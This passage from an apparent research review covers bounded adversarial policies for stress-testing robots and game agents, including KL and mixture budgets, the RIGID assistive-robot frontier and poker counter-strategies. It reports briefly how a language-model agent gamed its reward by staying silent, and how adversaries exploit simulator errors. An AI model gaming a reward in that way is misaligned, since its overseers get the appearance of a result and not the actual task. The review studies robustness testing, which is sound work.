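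They prove that any fixed Rényi budget keeps the change in average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. But their bound does not shrink to zero as the budget does, so it is of little use for estimating how much damage a small budget allows. They also tested the method by training language models. Because common reward models look light-tailed, they created heavy tails artificially, for example by raising rewards to a high power. Higher-order Rényi penalties then limited reward inflation better than KL did. For a robot test, this supports using a divergence such as chi-squared when the possible losses are very large and the tester trusts the reference's rare behaviour.

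Some of the damage may exist only in the simulator. The adversary minimises the simulated return, which equals the real return plus some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is about optimisers that exploit errors of this kind. An adversary that barely diverges from the reference behaviour might exploit a fault in the simulated physics to cause a violent collision in simulation, when the real robot would have been unharmed.

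That analysis partly assumes that the error is independent of the true quantity, here the real return. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and gives an example in which the expected true quantity falls to zero as the measured one rises. In a robot test, the runs with the greatest simulated damage could then be the least harmful in reality. A tester can guard against this by replaying the failures in a second simulator or, where it is safe, on the physical robot.

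### Simple acts that nobody has done before

A learned reference also cannot rule out strange reactions to situations that its data do not cover. If the robot's arm stalls mid-task for the first time, an adversary can grab it and hold on until the session ends with only a modest divergence from the reference, even if no patient would ever do that.

Cohen and colleagues saw something similar in their language-model experiment. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and it received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The ordinary language model played the student and was also the agent's reference. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing, which often led the student to say nothing as well. The agent used most of its KL budget on its first few empty messages.

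Some experiments used a budget of 10 nats, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly say nothing to a student who is trying to talk. They conclude that the agent, though within 10 nats of the model, was probably more than 10 nats from real human conversation. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the ordinary model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

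More data helps only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They propose a more pessimistic model of people, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that the data still make credible. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the model requests human help with the remaining probability. If the true description of people is among the hypotheses, an agent's divergence from this model is at least as large as its divergence from people.

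Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this model, but a tester could approximate it with several fitted models. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001% to a sudden lunge. An adversary that lunges in 10% of runs has a KL divergence of 0.24 nats from the models' average, but 0.84 nats from the pessimistic combination.

Pessimism suits Cohen and colleagues because they want to stop an agent from doing anything that people would never do. For a tester, though, if the reference wrongly excludes a lunge that patients do make, the test will miss a real danger and the robot will look safer than it is. Including an impossible lunge will produce a false failure, but that mistake is usually easier to correct because someone can check it by watching the recording. A tester should therefore be reluctant to exclude unusual behaviour and should expect to review some implausible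 failures.

### Users unlike the average person

Some behaviour that is easy to tell apart from the average still happens every day. Suppose again that 1% of people in the reference population have a strong tremor, and that the robot always fails with them and always succeeds with everyone else. A KL budget of 0.05 nats lets the adversary raise the share of sessions with a tremor from 1% to 5.5%. The robot still succeeds in 94.5% of sessions, which looks like a good result even though it fails every patient with a strong tremor.

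The 4.6 nats needed for a tremor in every session would also let the adversary do many things that no patient does. A better approach is to fit a separate reference to people with tremors. The robot would then fail even with a budget of zero, and the tester could use a small budget to explore variations in how those patients move.

This objection is probably the most serious one for assistive robots, because many people who need them move differently from the average person. A small divergence from the average also does not show that anyone would have a reason to move that way, or that the robot's users would consider the movement natural.

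### Choosing the budget

He and colleagues avoid choosing δ by reporting the whole natural-adversarial frontier. This helps because a single budget might fall just short of the point where a robot starts to fail, and because people with different standards can read different parts of the curve.

The frontier does not remove the choice, though, because someone still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough, and two robots' frontiers may cross. Suppose robot A has a harm score of 1 with people whose naturalness score is below 0.4, and 0.1 with everyone else. Robot B has a harm score of 0.5 with people whose naturalness score is below 0.9, and 0.1 with everyone else. The area under each frontier is 0.46. Robot A is much better with people who behave fairly normally, but the area does not reflect this because it gives equal weight to every level of naturalness, including very strange behaviour.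 He and colleagues warn that the area can hide dangerous outliers and that readers still need the full plot.

A tester could choose a KL budget based on how often the robot will be used. For a tester who cares about events that happen once in 100 sessions, a budget of 4.6 nats is far too large, even though it is the divergence needed to make such an event happen every time. In the earlier example with four behaviours, the worst 1% of ordinary runs have an average return of −5, while an adversary with this budget leans into the robot in 75% of runs and lowers the average return to −35.

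The mismatch disappears if the tester caps the likelihood ratio, so that the adversary can make no run more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference. The lowest average return the adversary can cause then equals the average of the worst 1% of ordinary runs, which is −5. This cap is the limiting case of a Rényi budget as α goes to infinity. It is also an f-divergence budget, with f equal to 0 up to a ratio of 100 and infinite above it. A hospital might want to know the average over its worst 1% of runs, although the figure is only as good as the reference's estimate of how often rare events occur.

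A tester could also measure how much real people differ from each other. With recordings of 50 people, the tester could fit the reference to 49 of them, measure how far the remaining person diverges from it, and repeat this for each person. If 45 of the 50 are within 2 nats, a budget of 2 nats covers 90% of them. Marking this value on the frontier would show readers whether the robot fails at a divergence that real people reach.

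A budget limits how much the adversary departs from reference behaviour, but not in what way. The 50 people may differ mainly in how fast they move or how often they fidget. With the same 2 nats, the adversary in the four-behaviour example can lean into the robot in 38% of runs, which perhaps none of the 50 would ever do. Publishing the whole frontier does not solve this, because every point on it has the same ambiguity. The tester still has to watch what the adversary does at each point and compare it with the recordings of real people.

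## Testing assistive robots with simulated people

RIGID, which He and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023, was tested on a simulated robot that scratches a person's itch. Its adversaries made the robot fail while staying fairly close to the reference behaviour. At similar levels of naturalness, they did more harm than ordinary users or an expert trying to break the robot. The experiments do not show how often real patients would move this way, because the reference person was simulated and the studies with people were small.

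### The robot and its training partner

The itch-scratching task comes from Assistive Gym, a simulator for robots that help people with activities such as feeding and dressing. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot and the person both gain reward when the robot scratches the itch and lose reward when it touches the body anywhere else. A run lasts 100 steps, or about 15 seconds, and succeeds if the robot makes meaningful contact for 25 steps.

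He and colleagues made the original task easier by placing the itch in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm. They also added a penalty for hitting parts of the body other than the arms, because the original reward did not fully account for wild swings and knocks.

The victim learned to assist the simulated reference person mainly by imitating the robot that had trained alongside that person, and partly by trial and error. Victims trained this way succeeded nearly 100% of the time with this partner. They had practised with nobody else, so their success rate is weak evidence of how well they would assist a different person.

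A movement counts as natural in these experiments if it resembles the 40 recorded runs, about ten minutes in all, of such a pair.

### Reading the frontier

The frontier plots each adversary's naturalness on the horizontal axis and its harm score on the vertical axis. The harm score is based on the robot's return, with −200 or better scoring 0 and −1,400 or worse scoring 1. He and colleagues chose these limits by acting out ordinary and harmful movements in virtual reality.

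For a robust robot, the frontier drops sharply as naturalness rises, because only very strange behaviour makes the robot fail. The area under the frontier is the average harm score over all levels of naturalness, so a smaller area is better. An area of 0.63 corresponds to an average return of about −956 with the worst simulated people found. Every return below −1,400 scores 1, so a bad collision adds as much to the area as a much worse one.

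The naturalness score partly depends on what the robot does, because its inputs include the robot's pose and velocity and the contact forces. Suppose the person jerks their arm once, at step 20, and the robot spins wildly for the remaining 80 steps. The reference recordings contain no spinning robots, so the discriminator could label all 80 steps unnatural and give this person a naturalness of about 0.2, even though the person made only one unusual movement. The frontier may therefore understate the danger of small movements that set off long failures.

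A separate discriminator is also trained for each value of the penalty weight λ. Two points on the same frontier may therefore have naturalness scores from different discriminators, which makes small horizontal differences between them hard to interpret.

### Small movements, large failures

Without a penalty for unnatural behaviour, the adversary learned to hide its arm where the robot could not reach the itch. On their project page, He and colleagues call this failure acceptable, since ordinary users are unlikely to do it and safety measures could prevent it. With the penalty, the adversary found a small jerk of the arm that made the robot flail and spin, which they consider much more worrying. In other failures, the robot hit the person's head.

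There were many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary in this range still spends much of its time in situations that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the reference. But at 0.4 the discriminator rejects 60% of the situations, so "natural" overstates how closely the lower end resembles the reference.

### Checks with real people

He and colleagues ran several studies to find out whether the frontier agrees with human behaviour and human judgement.

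| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 8 novices | Watched three reference runs, then moved in a similar way in virtual reality while the robot assisted them | All their behaviour fell below the frontier |
| Deliberate attack | 1 expert, an author of the paper | Tried to make the robot collide with them in virtual reality | All the expert's behaviour fell below the frontier |
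| Similarity | 15 novices | Compared adversaries and users with similar naturalness scores | They saw no large difference in resemblance to the reference |
| Danger | 5 novices | Rated 30 pairs of runs with similar naturalness but different harm scores | Runs with higher harm scores looked more dangerous |
| Naturalness | 5 novices | Rated 30 pairs of runs with similar harm scores but different naturalness | Runs with higher naturalness looked more like the reference |

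The studies in virtual reality tested whether the frontier encloses every failure that people can produce. Eight novices are too few to reveal rare failures. If one user in ten made a movement worse than anything on the frontier, a sample of eight would include no such users 43% of the time. Finding none in eight shows, with 95% confidence, only that such users make up at most 31% of the population. The novices were also told to imitate the reference runs, so they had little reason to do anything unusual.

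The expert was a harder test because they were trying to cause a collision. RIGID found more harmful behaviour than the expert at the same level of naturalness, and the expert's failures tended to look exaggerated. This is good evidence that the search can find worse failures than one person improvising, but not that the frontier is realistic. A discriminator that rated everything as natural would place the worst adversaries at the far right of the plot, and all the human data would still fall below them.

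The similarity study addresses that possibility. Participants saw a reference run beside two still snapshots, one from an adversary and one from a user, and chose the snapshot that better matched the reference. A still image cannot show a sudden movement, and RIGID's discriminator also evaluates one moment at a time, so behaviour with strange timing could pass both tests.

Fifteen people are also too few to establish that two kinds of movement look equally natural. If eight of them preferred the adversary, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all raters with that preference would run from 27% to 79%. Asking each person several questions narrows this range only somewhat, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

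The danger study's scoring is flawed. Participants rated from 0 to 7 how well the robot scratched the itch and how much danger it caused, and He and colleagues subtracted the first rating from the second. Of two harmless robots, the one that missed the itch would therefore score as more dangerous. The sample is also small. Five raters who were each equally likely to lean either way would all lean the same way one time in 16. The 150 ratings in each five-person study can show that those five people were consistent, but they provide little evidence about whether others would agree.

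The raters compared the adversary's movements with those of the simulated reference person. None of them had to judge whether a real patient might move like the adversary.

He and colleagues also conclude that the frontier can predict how robots perform in use. The expert attacked two robots that differed only in the random seed used in training, and found the one with the larger area easier to break. Extending an arm was enough to send that robot into an unstable spin. This result agrees with the frontier, but a useless measure would also rank two robots correctly half the time. He and colleagues also describe the expert's report as anecdotal.

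### Four ways to train the robot

He and colleagues used the area under the frontier to compare four training methods:

- **Ordinary training:** the robot practises with one simulated person.
- **Population training:** the robot practises with three simulated people whose training started from different random seeds. The method comes from earlier work by Czempin and Gleave.
- **PALM:** the robot practises with a varied population and learns a compact description of how each person behaves, which it estimates from recent movements. The method comes from *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023).
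- **Retraining on found failures:** the ordinary robot continues its training, with adversaries from its own frontier as partners 15% of the time. He and colleagues chose these adversaries by hand, taking those that lowered the return most at naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate with ordinary simulated people |
|---|---|---|
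| Ordinary | 0.630 | 100% |
| Population | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Retrained on found failures | 0.473 | 100% |

According to the paper's text, existing robustness methods improve on ordinary training by this measure. However, PALM has a larger area than the ordinary robot, which is worse. PALM was also trained with itches anywhere on both arms, whereas the standard task uses two fixed spots, so the difference may not come from the method alone.

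Population training lowered the area by 7%, but the resulting robot failed about one ordinary person in six. That reduction would not justify the failure rate for a robot that mostly meets ordinary people.

The table gives one area per method, without error bars. Robots that differ only in their random seed have visibly different frontiers, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the search is noisy. The gaps of about 0.04 between ordinary training and the two existing methods could easily be due to chance, but the retrained robot's improvement of 0.157 is less likely to be.

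The retrained robot has a different advantage, because its training cases came from the same measure that is used to score it. A new search against it can find new failures, so the test need not simply repeat the training set. But it is still a search for the same kind of failure, with the same type of discriminator and the same idea of natural movement. A different kind of attack might still succeed, as it did against the retrained runners of Gleave and colleagues. A search with another divergence, or another attempt by the expert, would be a fairer test. The virtual reality studies covered only robots with ordinary training.

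Separate work on feeding robots gives some support to training with difficult partners. Osa and Harada (2024), in *Robustifying a Policy in Multi-Agent RL with Diverse Cooperative Behaviors*, trained one simulated person to cooperate in many styles, such as turning their head in different ways to meet the spoon. In half of the training runs, the person used the style that the robot was predicted to handle worst. This adversary can do only limited harm because the person is trying to be fed in every style.

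Each robot then worked with simulated people it had not trained with. On one robot, ordinary training with PPO gave an average return of 115 with the familiar partner and 47 with unfamiliar ones. Averaged over four robots, practising with many partner styles raised the return with unfamiliar partners by 29 points, and choosing the worst style added only one more. With TD3, another learning algorithm, the gains were 8 and 20 points, so the value of the adversarial choice depends heavily on the algorithm.

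### The cost of a frontier

Computing the four frontiers in the comparison would take about 2,600 processor-core hours, at 648 each. He et al. warn that the method does not apply to tasks where learning is difficult for the adversary, for example because rewards are rare.

Newer simulators could make the search much faster. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five assistive tasks, including scratching, to run on graphics processors. They report that a training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes on one processor, compared with roughly 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym. RIGID's 54 runs add up to about 31 million steps, which would take around 16 minutes at that speed, ignoring the time needed to train the discriminators. Trying 56 training configurations for every adversary would take about 15 hours.

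Assistax is fast because it simplifies the physics, representing bodies and furniture with basic shapes and ignoring some collisions. An adversary could exploit these simplifications, so any failures it causes would need checking in a more detailed simulator.

Assistax also includes 630 trained simulated people for each task. They differ in how much force and speed they prefer, and some have limited arm mobility. Because Hinckeldey and colleagues released the policies, a tester could calculate the probability of each action and use an exact KL penalty without a discriminator. The policies with limited mobility could also serve as a separate reference for people with similar disabilities.

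Their own experiment shows why one reference person is too few. They trained robots with five of these people and tested them with 625 others. Performance dropped significantly, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to new preferences about how to do the task. The five people had similar priorities by design, and the drop was much smaller when the training group was larger or more varied.

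### Robots around active people, 2025 and 2026

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still found a lack of systematic tools for assessing safety weaknesses in human-robot interaction. It called for simulated people and data-driven models of human behaviour. Several new tests put robots next to moving simulated people, but these generally follow a script and do not search for the robot's weaknesses.

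*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot policies on 13 simulated tasks. The policies succeeded in 43% to 53% of runs when a person gave them instructions and in 37% to 50% when they worked with a person. When a person intruded on the task, all three succeeded in only 10%. The robots often carried on with their original plan after the interruption.

HRIBench uses the same intrusions for every robot and does not adapt their timing to the robot being tested. This makes comparisons fair, but a robot could do well because none of the intrusions hits its weak point. A bounded adversary is trained to find the weak point of each robot separately, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case if the training succeeds.

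*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses 37 tasks in which people signal what they want, do part of the job, interrupt the robot or work nearby. A scripted controller with full information about the person succeeded 99% of the time, so the tasks are feasible. The best learned policy succeeded 19% of the time.

Much of this failure comes from poor handling of objects. To measure the effect of people more directly, Zhou and colleagues trained one type of policy on tasks without people. It succeeded in 42% of runs when nobody was there and in 10% when a person took part. Training with simulated people raised the 10% to 15%.

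Their results also show why success and safety need separate scores. The policy with the highest success rate, 19%, collided with the person in 21% of runs, while another policy succeeded in 10% and collided in 10%. The second policy may have collided less often partly because it did less near the person. An assistive robot's return combines task progress with penalties for contact, so a single harm score can hide the difference between task failure and unsafe contact.

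On a physical robot, a policy trained in simulation without people emptied a bin in 40% of trials when working alone. Its success rate fell to 13% when a person did part of the task and to zero when a person interrupted. Training with simulated people raised the success rate on the shared task from 13% to 33% but did not help with interruptions. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

The simulated people in HARP-Bench use recorded human movements, but a script determines what they do and largely when they do it. A modest extension would let an adversary choose the timing, with a limit on how far it can diverge from the script's random timing. Each gesture would stay realistic while the adversary searched for the moment at which the robot handles it worst.

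Other projects focus on training. *HABIT* (2026) reports that demonstrations involving people substantially reduced collisions, missed gestures and cases where the robot started before the person had finished. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), one person operates the robot while another plays the adversary and makes reversible changes to the task. A human adversary has common sense that a learned one lacks, but the method sets no explicit limit on how unusual the changes may be. *GenPHRI* (2026) automatically generated 50 caregiving scenarios and tested policies on simulated bodies that were absent from training, which varies the person's body rather than their behaviour.

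Tests with real people remain essential where simulation is weak. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls a sleeve onto a moving arm. The simulator could not reliably model cloth on a moving person, so the researchers trained the robot in simulation with still arms, then improved it with 192 real trials. In a study with 12 people and 264 trials, some with uncooperative arm movements, the robot dressed 85% of the arm's length on average. An adversary trained in that simulator would have been of little use, because the simulated person could not move.

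### A reference made from real movement

No published work up to early December 2026 appears to have repeated RIGID with recordings of real people as the reference. The closest is *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai et al., 2026), which presents a simulated patient for robots that help people stand up or move from a chair. Zackory Erickson worked on both.

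The simulated patient learns from three rewards: one for taking part in the task, one for moving in varied ways, and one from a discriminator that compares its movements with motion-capture recordings. The recordings come from six people and include 12 demonstrations per task, each lasting 10 to 20 seconds. Without the discriminator, the patient's average realism score fell from 0.384 to 0.002, and it adopted unnatural postures to collect reward.

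This discriminator avoids two weaknesses of the one in RIGID. Its input describes only the person, so a spinning robot would not by itself make the person look unnatural. It also scores changes from one moment to the next, so it can detect some abrupt movements, though not a strange sequence over several seconds.

Ban and colleagues used the simulated patient to train robots. In simulation, the trained robots succeeded in 96% of attempts to help someone stand and 74% of attempts to lift and move them. The team tested only the standing task on a physical robot, with one able-bodied person, after further training on five real demonstrations.

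If this patient were rewarded for making the robot fail instead of for taking part, it would become a bounded adversary with a real human reference. Varying the weight on realism would then produce a frontier. The recordings would need to change, though, because they show people cooperating with a helper. For the standing task, the helper was a second person holding two sticks in place of the robot's arms. A frightened patient who pulled away would count as unnatural because nobody in the recordings did so.

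Ban and colleagues designed their simulated patient to respond to normal assistance, and they discarded runs in which unusual robot behaviour led to reactions outside the range for normal assistance. An adversarial test would need recordings of how people react when a robot stalls, slips or comes too close. These are difficult to collect safely, but a virtual-reality system like the one He and colleagues used could provide some without exposing anyone to a real robot arm.

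## Competitive games: an opponent only partly under the attacker's control

An attacker who hijacks one player in a game may not control every move. Liu and colleagues build their budget out of this partial control. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy ν with probability ε and its ordinary policy ρ with probability 1 − ε. The victim therefore faces the mixture

μ(b|s) = (1 − ε) ρ(b|s) + ε ν(b|s)

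and the attacker looks for the ν that makes the victim's return R(π, μ) as low as possible. With ε = 1, this is the unrestricted attack on the wrestlers and runners. With ε = 0, there is no attack.

To enforce a mixture budget, the simulator flips a biased coin before each of the opponent's moves to decide whether the attacker or the reference policy chooses the move. This requires no penalty weight or discriminator, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. The tester must be able to run the reference policy, not just have recordings of it. This is rarely a problem in games, where the ordinary opponent is usually a trained program.

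*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) had already used the same formula for a single agent. There, an adversary sometimes takes over the agent's actions, which represents a machine that does not always execute its controller's commands. Liu and colleagues apply the formula to the other player.

### What the coin flip allows

The mixture differs from the reference by exactly ε(ν − ρ), so the total variation distance between them is ε × TV(ν, ρ), which is at most ε in every state. However, some policies within a total variation distance of ε from the reference are not mixtures of this kind.

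If a defender leaves a gap 10% of the time and the victim can score only through that gap, a total variation budget of 0.1 lets the defender stop leaving it, so the victim never scores. With a mixture budget of 0.1, the ordinary policy still chooses 90% of the moves, so the gap appears at least 9% of the time. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that for uncertain transition probabilities, too, the mixture set lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius. The paper takes the mixture model from Huber's 1965 work on robust detection.

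A mixture budget is equivalent to a lower bound of 1 − ε on the likelihood ratio. The opponent must still do everything it ordinarily does at least 1 − ε times as often as before, and any policy that meets this bound can be written as a mixture. The constraint is therefore an f-divergence budget, with f equal to 0 for ratios of 1 − ε or more and infinite below that.

However, the ratio has no upper bound. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can use one step in ten for moves that the ordinary player never makes, which would make KL(μ‖ρ) infinite. The budget limits how often the opponent behaves abnormally, but not how far each move departs from normal play. It therefore suits a hijacked drone, which could do anything while under the attacker's control, better than a patient with a tremor, whose movements stay within a limited range.

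### How far a small budget goes

Liu and colleagues prove two bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ. The first is the limit on the victim's lost return from the discussion of transitions, 2ε/(1 − γ)². The second concerns the states that play visits. Let d(s) be the discounted share of time spent in state s. Then

Σ_s |d_μ(s) − d_ρ(s)| ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

In a single step, the attacker can change the distribution of the next state by at most 2ε. Each change carries over into later steps, which multiplies the total by γ/(1 − γ). The bound on return adds the loss from different rewards in the same state to the loss from visiting different states.

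With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the victim loses at most 4 of a possible 10 points of return, and the distribution of visited states shifts by at most 0.36 out of a possible 2. The bound on return becomes vacuous once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9. The bound on states becomes vacuous once ε reaches (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11.

Counting the steps before the attacker first gets control gives tighter limits. Until then, the game proceeds as it would without an attack, and the probability that the attacker has not had control in the first t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. Summing over the discounted steps gives a maximum loss of ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) and a maximum shift of 2γε/(1 − γ + γε). A game can reach both limits if a single move by the attacker permanently eliminates the victim.

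| ε | γ | Largest possible return | Bound on lost return | Sharper limit on lost return | Bound on state shift (maximum 2) | Sharper limit on state shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 100 | 400 | 67 | 3.96 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 100 | 4,000 | 96 | 39.6 | 1.90 |

Liu and colleagues interpret their bound to mean that an attacker needs a fairly large budget to do serious damage, which is true of short games. But in a long game with an irreversible mistake, an attacker who controls one move in fifty can reduce the victim's return by two thirds. Sumo is close to this case, since a player who leaves the ring loses at once.

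### Sumo with equal win rates

The bounds are almost uninformative for ε = 0.2 over a long bout, so the evidence that these attacks are unobtrusive comes from experiments. Liu and colleagues used RoboSumo, in which simulated multi-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring. They picked an attacker with ε = 0.2 and an unrestricted attacker that won equally often, then compared the victim's observations against each, using the observations that varied most. The partly controlled opponent shifted the distribution of these observations much less.

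Matching the win rates matters because an attacker that does very little will always look normal. The unrestricted attacker could have copied the restricted one's behaviour exactly, so it should be able to win at least as often. In a separate test with an undefended victim, attackers scored 0.59 with ε = 0.3 and 0.90 with full control, counting a tie as half a win. An unrestricted attacker that only equals one with ε = 0.2 is therefore probably much weaker than the best available one. The comparison shows that unrestricted training does not produce an unobtrusive way to win, which is unsurprising because its objective does not reward being unobtrusive.

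Other measurements compared ε = 0.3, 0.7 and 1 in three versions of the game, without matching win rates. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller shift in observed states for the restricted attackers, whether they measured it by Wasserstein distance, KL divergence or Hellinger distance. A cruder comparison, which lists ten of the victim's most variable observations against an ordinary opponent, a restricted attacker and an unrestricted one, is less clear. Both attackers' lists share nine entries with the ordinary list for the ant robots, and six for the spiders. The restricted attacker's list is closer to the ordinary one only for the bugs, where it shares eight entries and the unrestricted attacker's shares five.

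A budget can also change how quickly an attacker learns. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) describes a computer-security game in which an attacker can spread to new machines or destroy them, and one version limits the number of destructive actions. For more than half of the training, the defender did better against the attacker with no limit, even though in principle the limit can only help the defender. The defender did better against the limited attacker only after 1,769 episodes.

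Random exploration explains this. The attacker has fifteen actions, and only the five that spread the infection can gain territory. Once it has used up its destructive actions, those five are half of its remaining choices instead of a third, so it tries them more often. A tester who compares restricted and unrestricted attackers after a short training run could therefore conclude that the budget makes attacks stronger.

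### Why alternating training can go in circles

Retraining a victim against one adversary tends to leave it open to others, as the runners showed. A common remedy is to keep training both sides, so that the victim faces a changing series of attackers. Liu and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show why this can fail. If the victim plays rock, the attacker learns paper. The victim then switches to scissors, the attacker switches to rock, and the cycle continues. At each point the victim always plays one move, so the right reply beats it every round. A victim that chose at random, playing each move a third of the time, would break even on average.

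Small, equal steps do not solve the problem, because each player is still responding to the other's previous policy. Liu and colleagues tried five training methods on this game, and the four in which both players learned at the same speed failed to reach low exploitability. They define this as the negative of the victim's return against the worst attacker within the mixture budget.

In the fifth method, the attacker fully worked out its best reply before the victim took each small step. If the victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the best reply is paper, which gains the attacker 0.3 points per round. Against paper, the victim benefits from less rock and more scissors, so a step of 0.1 changes its mixture to 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. The best reply then gains 0.1. After a further step of 0.05, the best reply gains 0.05. Each step responds to the victim's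 worst weakness at that point, so the victim approaches an even mixture as the steps shrink.

Finding a complete best reply at every step takes a lot of computation in a large game. A less demanding method updates both players continuously but gives the attacker a much higher learning rate, so the attacker stays close to its best reply while the victim changes slowly. Liu and colleagues call this timescale separation.

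Both versions provably bring the victim's average exploitability over training arbitrarily close to its minimum. With a full best reply, the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the permitted gap from that minimum, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. The version that uses less computation per step is far slower in theory. To make the gap ten times smaller, the attacker's learning rate in the proof shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the victim's by a factor of 100 million.

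The mixture budget is convenient in the proof because averaging the ordinary opponent's moves into the rewards and transitions produces a new game in which the attacker has full control. Existing results for zero-sum Markov games then apply.

The theorem covers only tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state, so it does not apply to a neural network controlling a robot's joints. It also requires a bounded mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play visits a state with how often play starts there. If every bout begins from the same position, this ratio is infinite for the positions that follow, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues note that a bounded coefficient is a standard assumption for this kind of analysis and weaker than some alternatives. *PATROL* (2023) also presents its method as the first provable defence against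 adversarial policies in two-player competitive games, so the claim to be first is contested.

Kuhn poker uses only three cards, so a computer can find the attacker's best reply by searching the whole game. Training against that reply gave the fastest convergence and the lowest exploitability. A sufficiently large difference in learning rates did almost as well, and equal rates did worse.

In sumo, the victim's score swung back and forth under equal-rate training but settled quickly under two-speed training. Liu and colleagues then attacked the trained victims with PPO. The two-speed victims held up better than those trained with equal rates, with self-play, or with fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past policies. Liu and colleagues also tested victims whose designer had misjudged the attacker's budget. The table gives the attacker's score, so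 lower is better for the victim.

| Victim's training | Attack with ε = 0.3 | Attack with ε = 0.7 | Attack with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence for ε = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Defence for ε = 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Defence for ε = 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The best defence in each column is the one trained for that budget, but overestimating the budget does less harm than underestimating it. A victim trained for full control does 0.06 worse than the best defence when the attacker has ε = 0.3, while one trained for ε = 0.3 does 0.21 worse when the attacker has full control. On these figures, a designer who is unsure of the budget should train for a higher one.

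### Restricted Nash response in poker

A mixture budget also changes the best defence. When the budget is small, the victim should exploit the opponent's habit and accept a limited loss if the habit changes. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors ordinarily plays rock, but an attacker chooses its move a fifth of the time (ε = 0.2). The victim should always play paper, which wins four rounds in five even if the attacker always chooses scissors. The victim needs to mix in other moves only when ε exceeds one third.

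Poker researchers developed this compromise long before anyone applied it to adversarial policies. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) considers a new version of a previously studied program, which might be expected to play 75% of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. The paper's restricted Nash response is the best strategy against an opponent that follows the old model with probability p and otherwise plays to win, knowing how the response was built. In the notation used here, ρ is the model and ε is 1 − p.

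The simpler approach is to compute the best response to the model and rely on it. Johanson and colleagues did this for seven programs that play two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, then played each response against all seven and one near-equilibrium program. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. For the restricted responses, they chose p so that the worst possible loss was about 100.

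| Program modelled | Best response against that program | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response against that program | Restricted response, average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 without modelling its opponents. Each best response won heavily against the program it was built to exploit but lost on average overall. The restricted responses gave up some, and sometimes most, of that profit but remained profitable on average.

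The same method produced S1399 and S1239, using different amounts of computation. A best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for one built for S1239 itself. A restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for one built for S1239. The restriction seems to steer the strategy towards weaknesses that the two programs share. A designer who trains a robot against an imperfect model of people would want the same effect.

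Johanson and colleagues flip their coin once per hand and hide the result, so the opponent is either the model or a free player for the whole hand. The response's average winnings are then p times its result against the model plus (1 − p) times its worst-case result. Because the restricted response maximises this sum, no strategy with an equally good worst case can win more from the model.

That simple sum no longer holds when the coin is flipped at every step, and much of the protection is lost. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, an attacker who controls one whole run in fifty can lower the average return by at most 2 points out of 100, while an attacker who controls one step in fifty can lower it by 67.

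*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) moved the coin flip to each decision. This gives the formula that Liu and colleagues later used, except that the probability varies by situation, because a model built from observed hands is reliable only where there are many observations. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, putting more trust in the model made the original restricted response both easier to exploit and less profitable.

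In one version of the new method, trust in the model rises steadily over the first ten observations of a situation and then stays at a chosen maximum. In situations with no observations, the opponent is completely free. The resulting strategies performed well with any amount of data, though the profit from 100 or 1,000 games was very small.

A tester could apply this idea to bounded adversaries by setting ε high in situations that the recordings seldom cover and low in those they cover well. The adversary would then have the most freedom where the reference is least reliable.

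### Budgets in games since 2025

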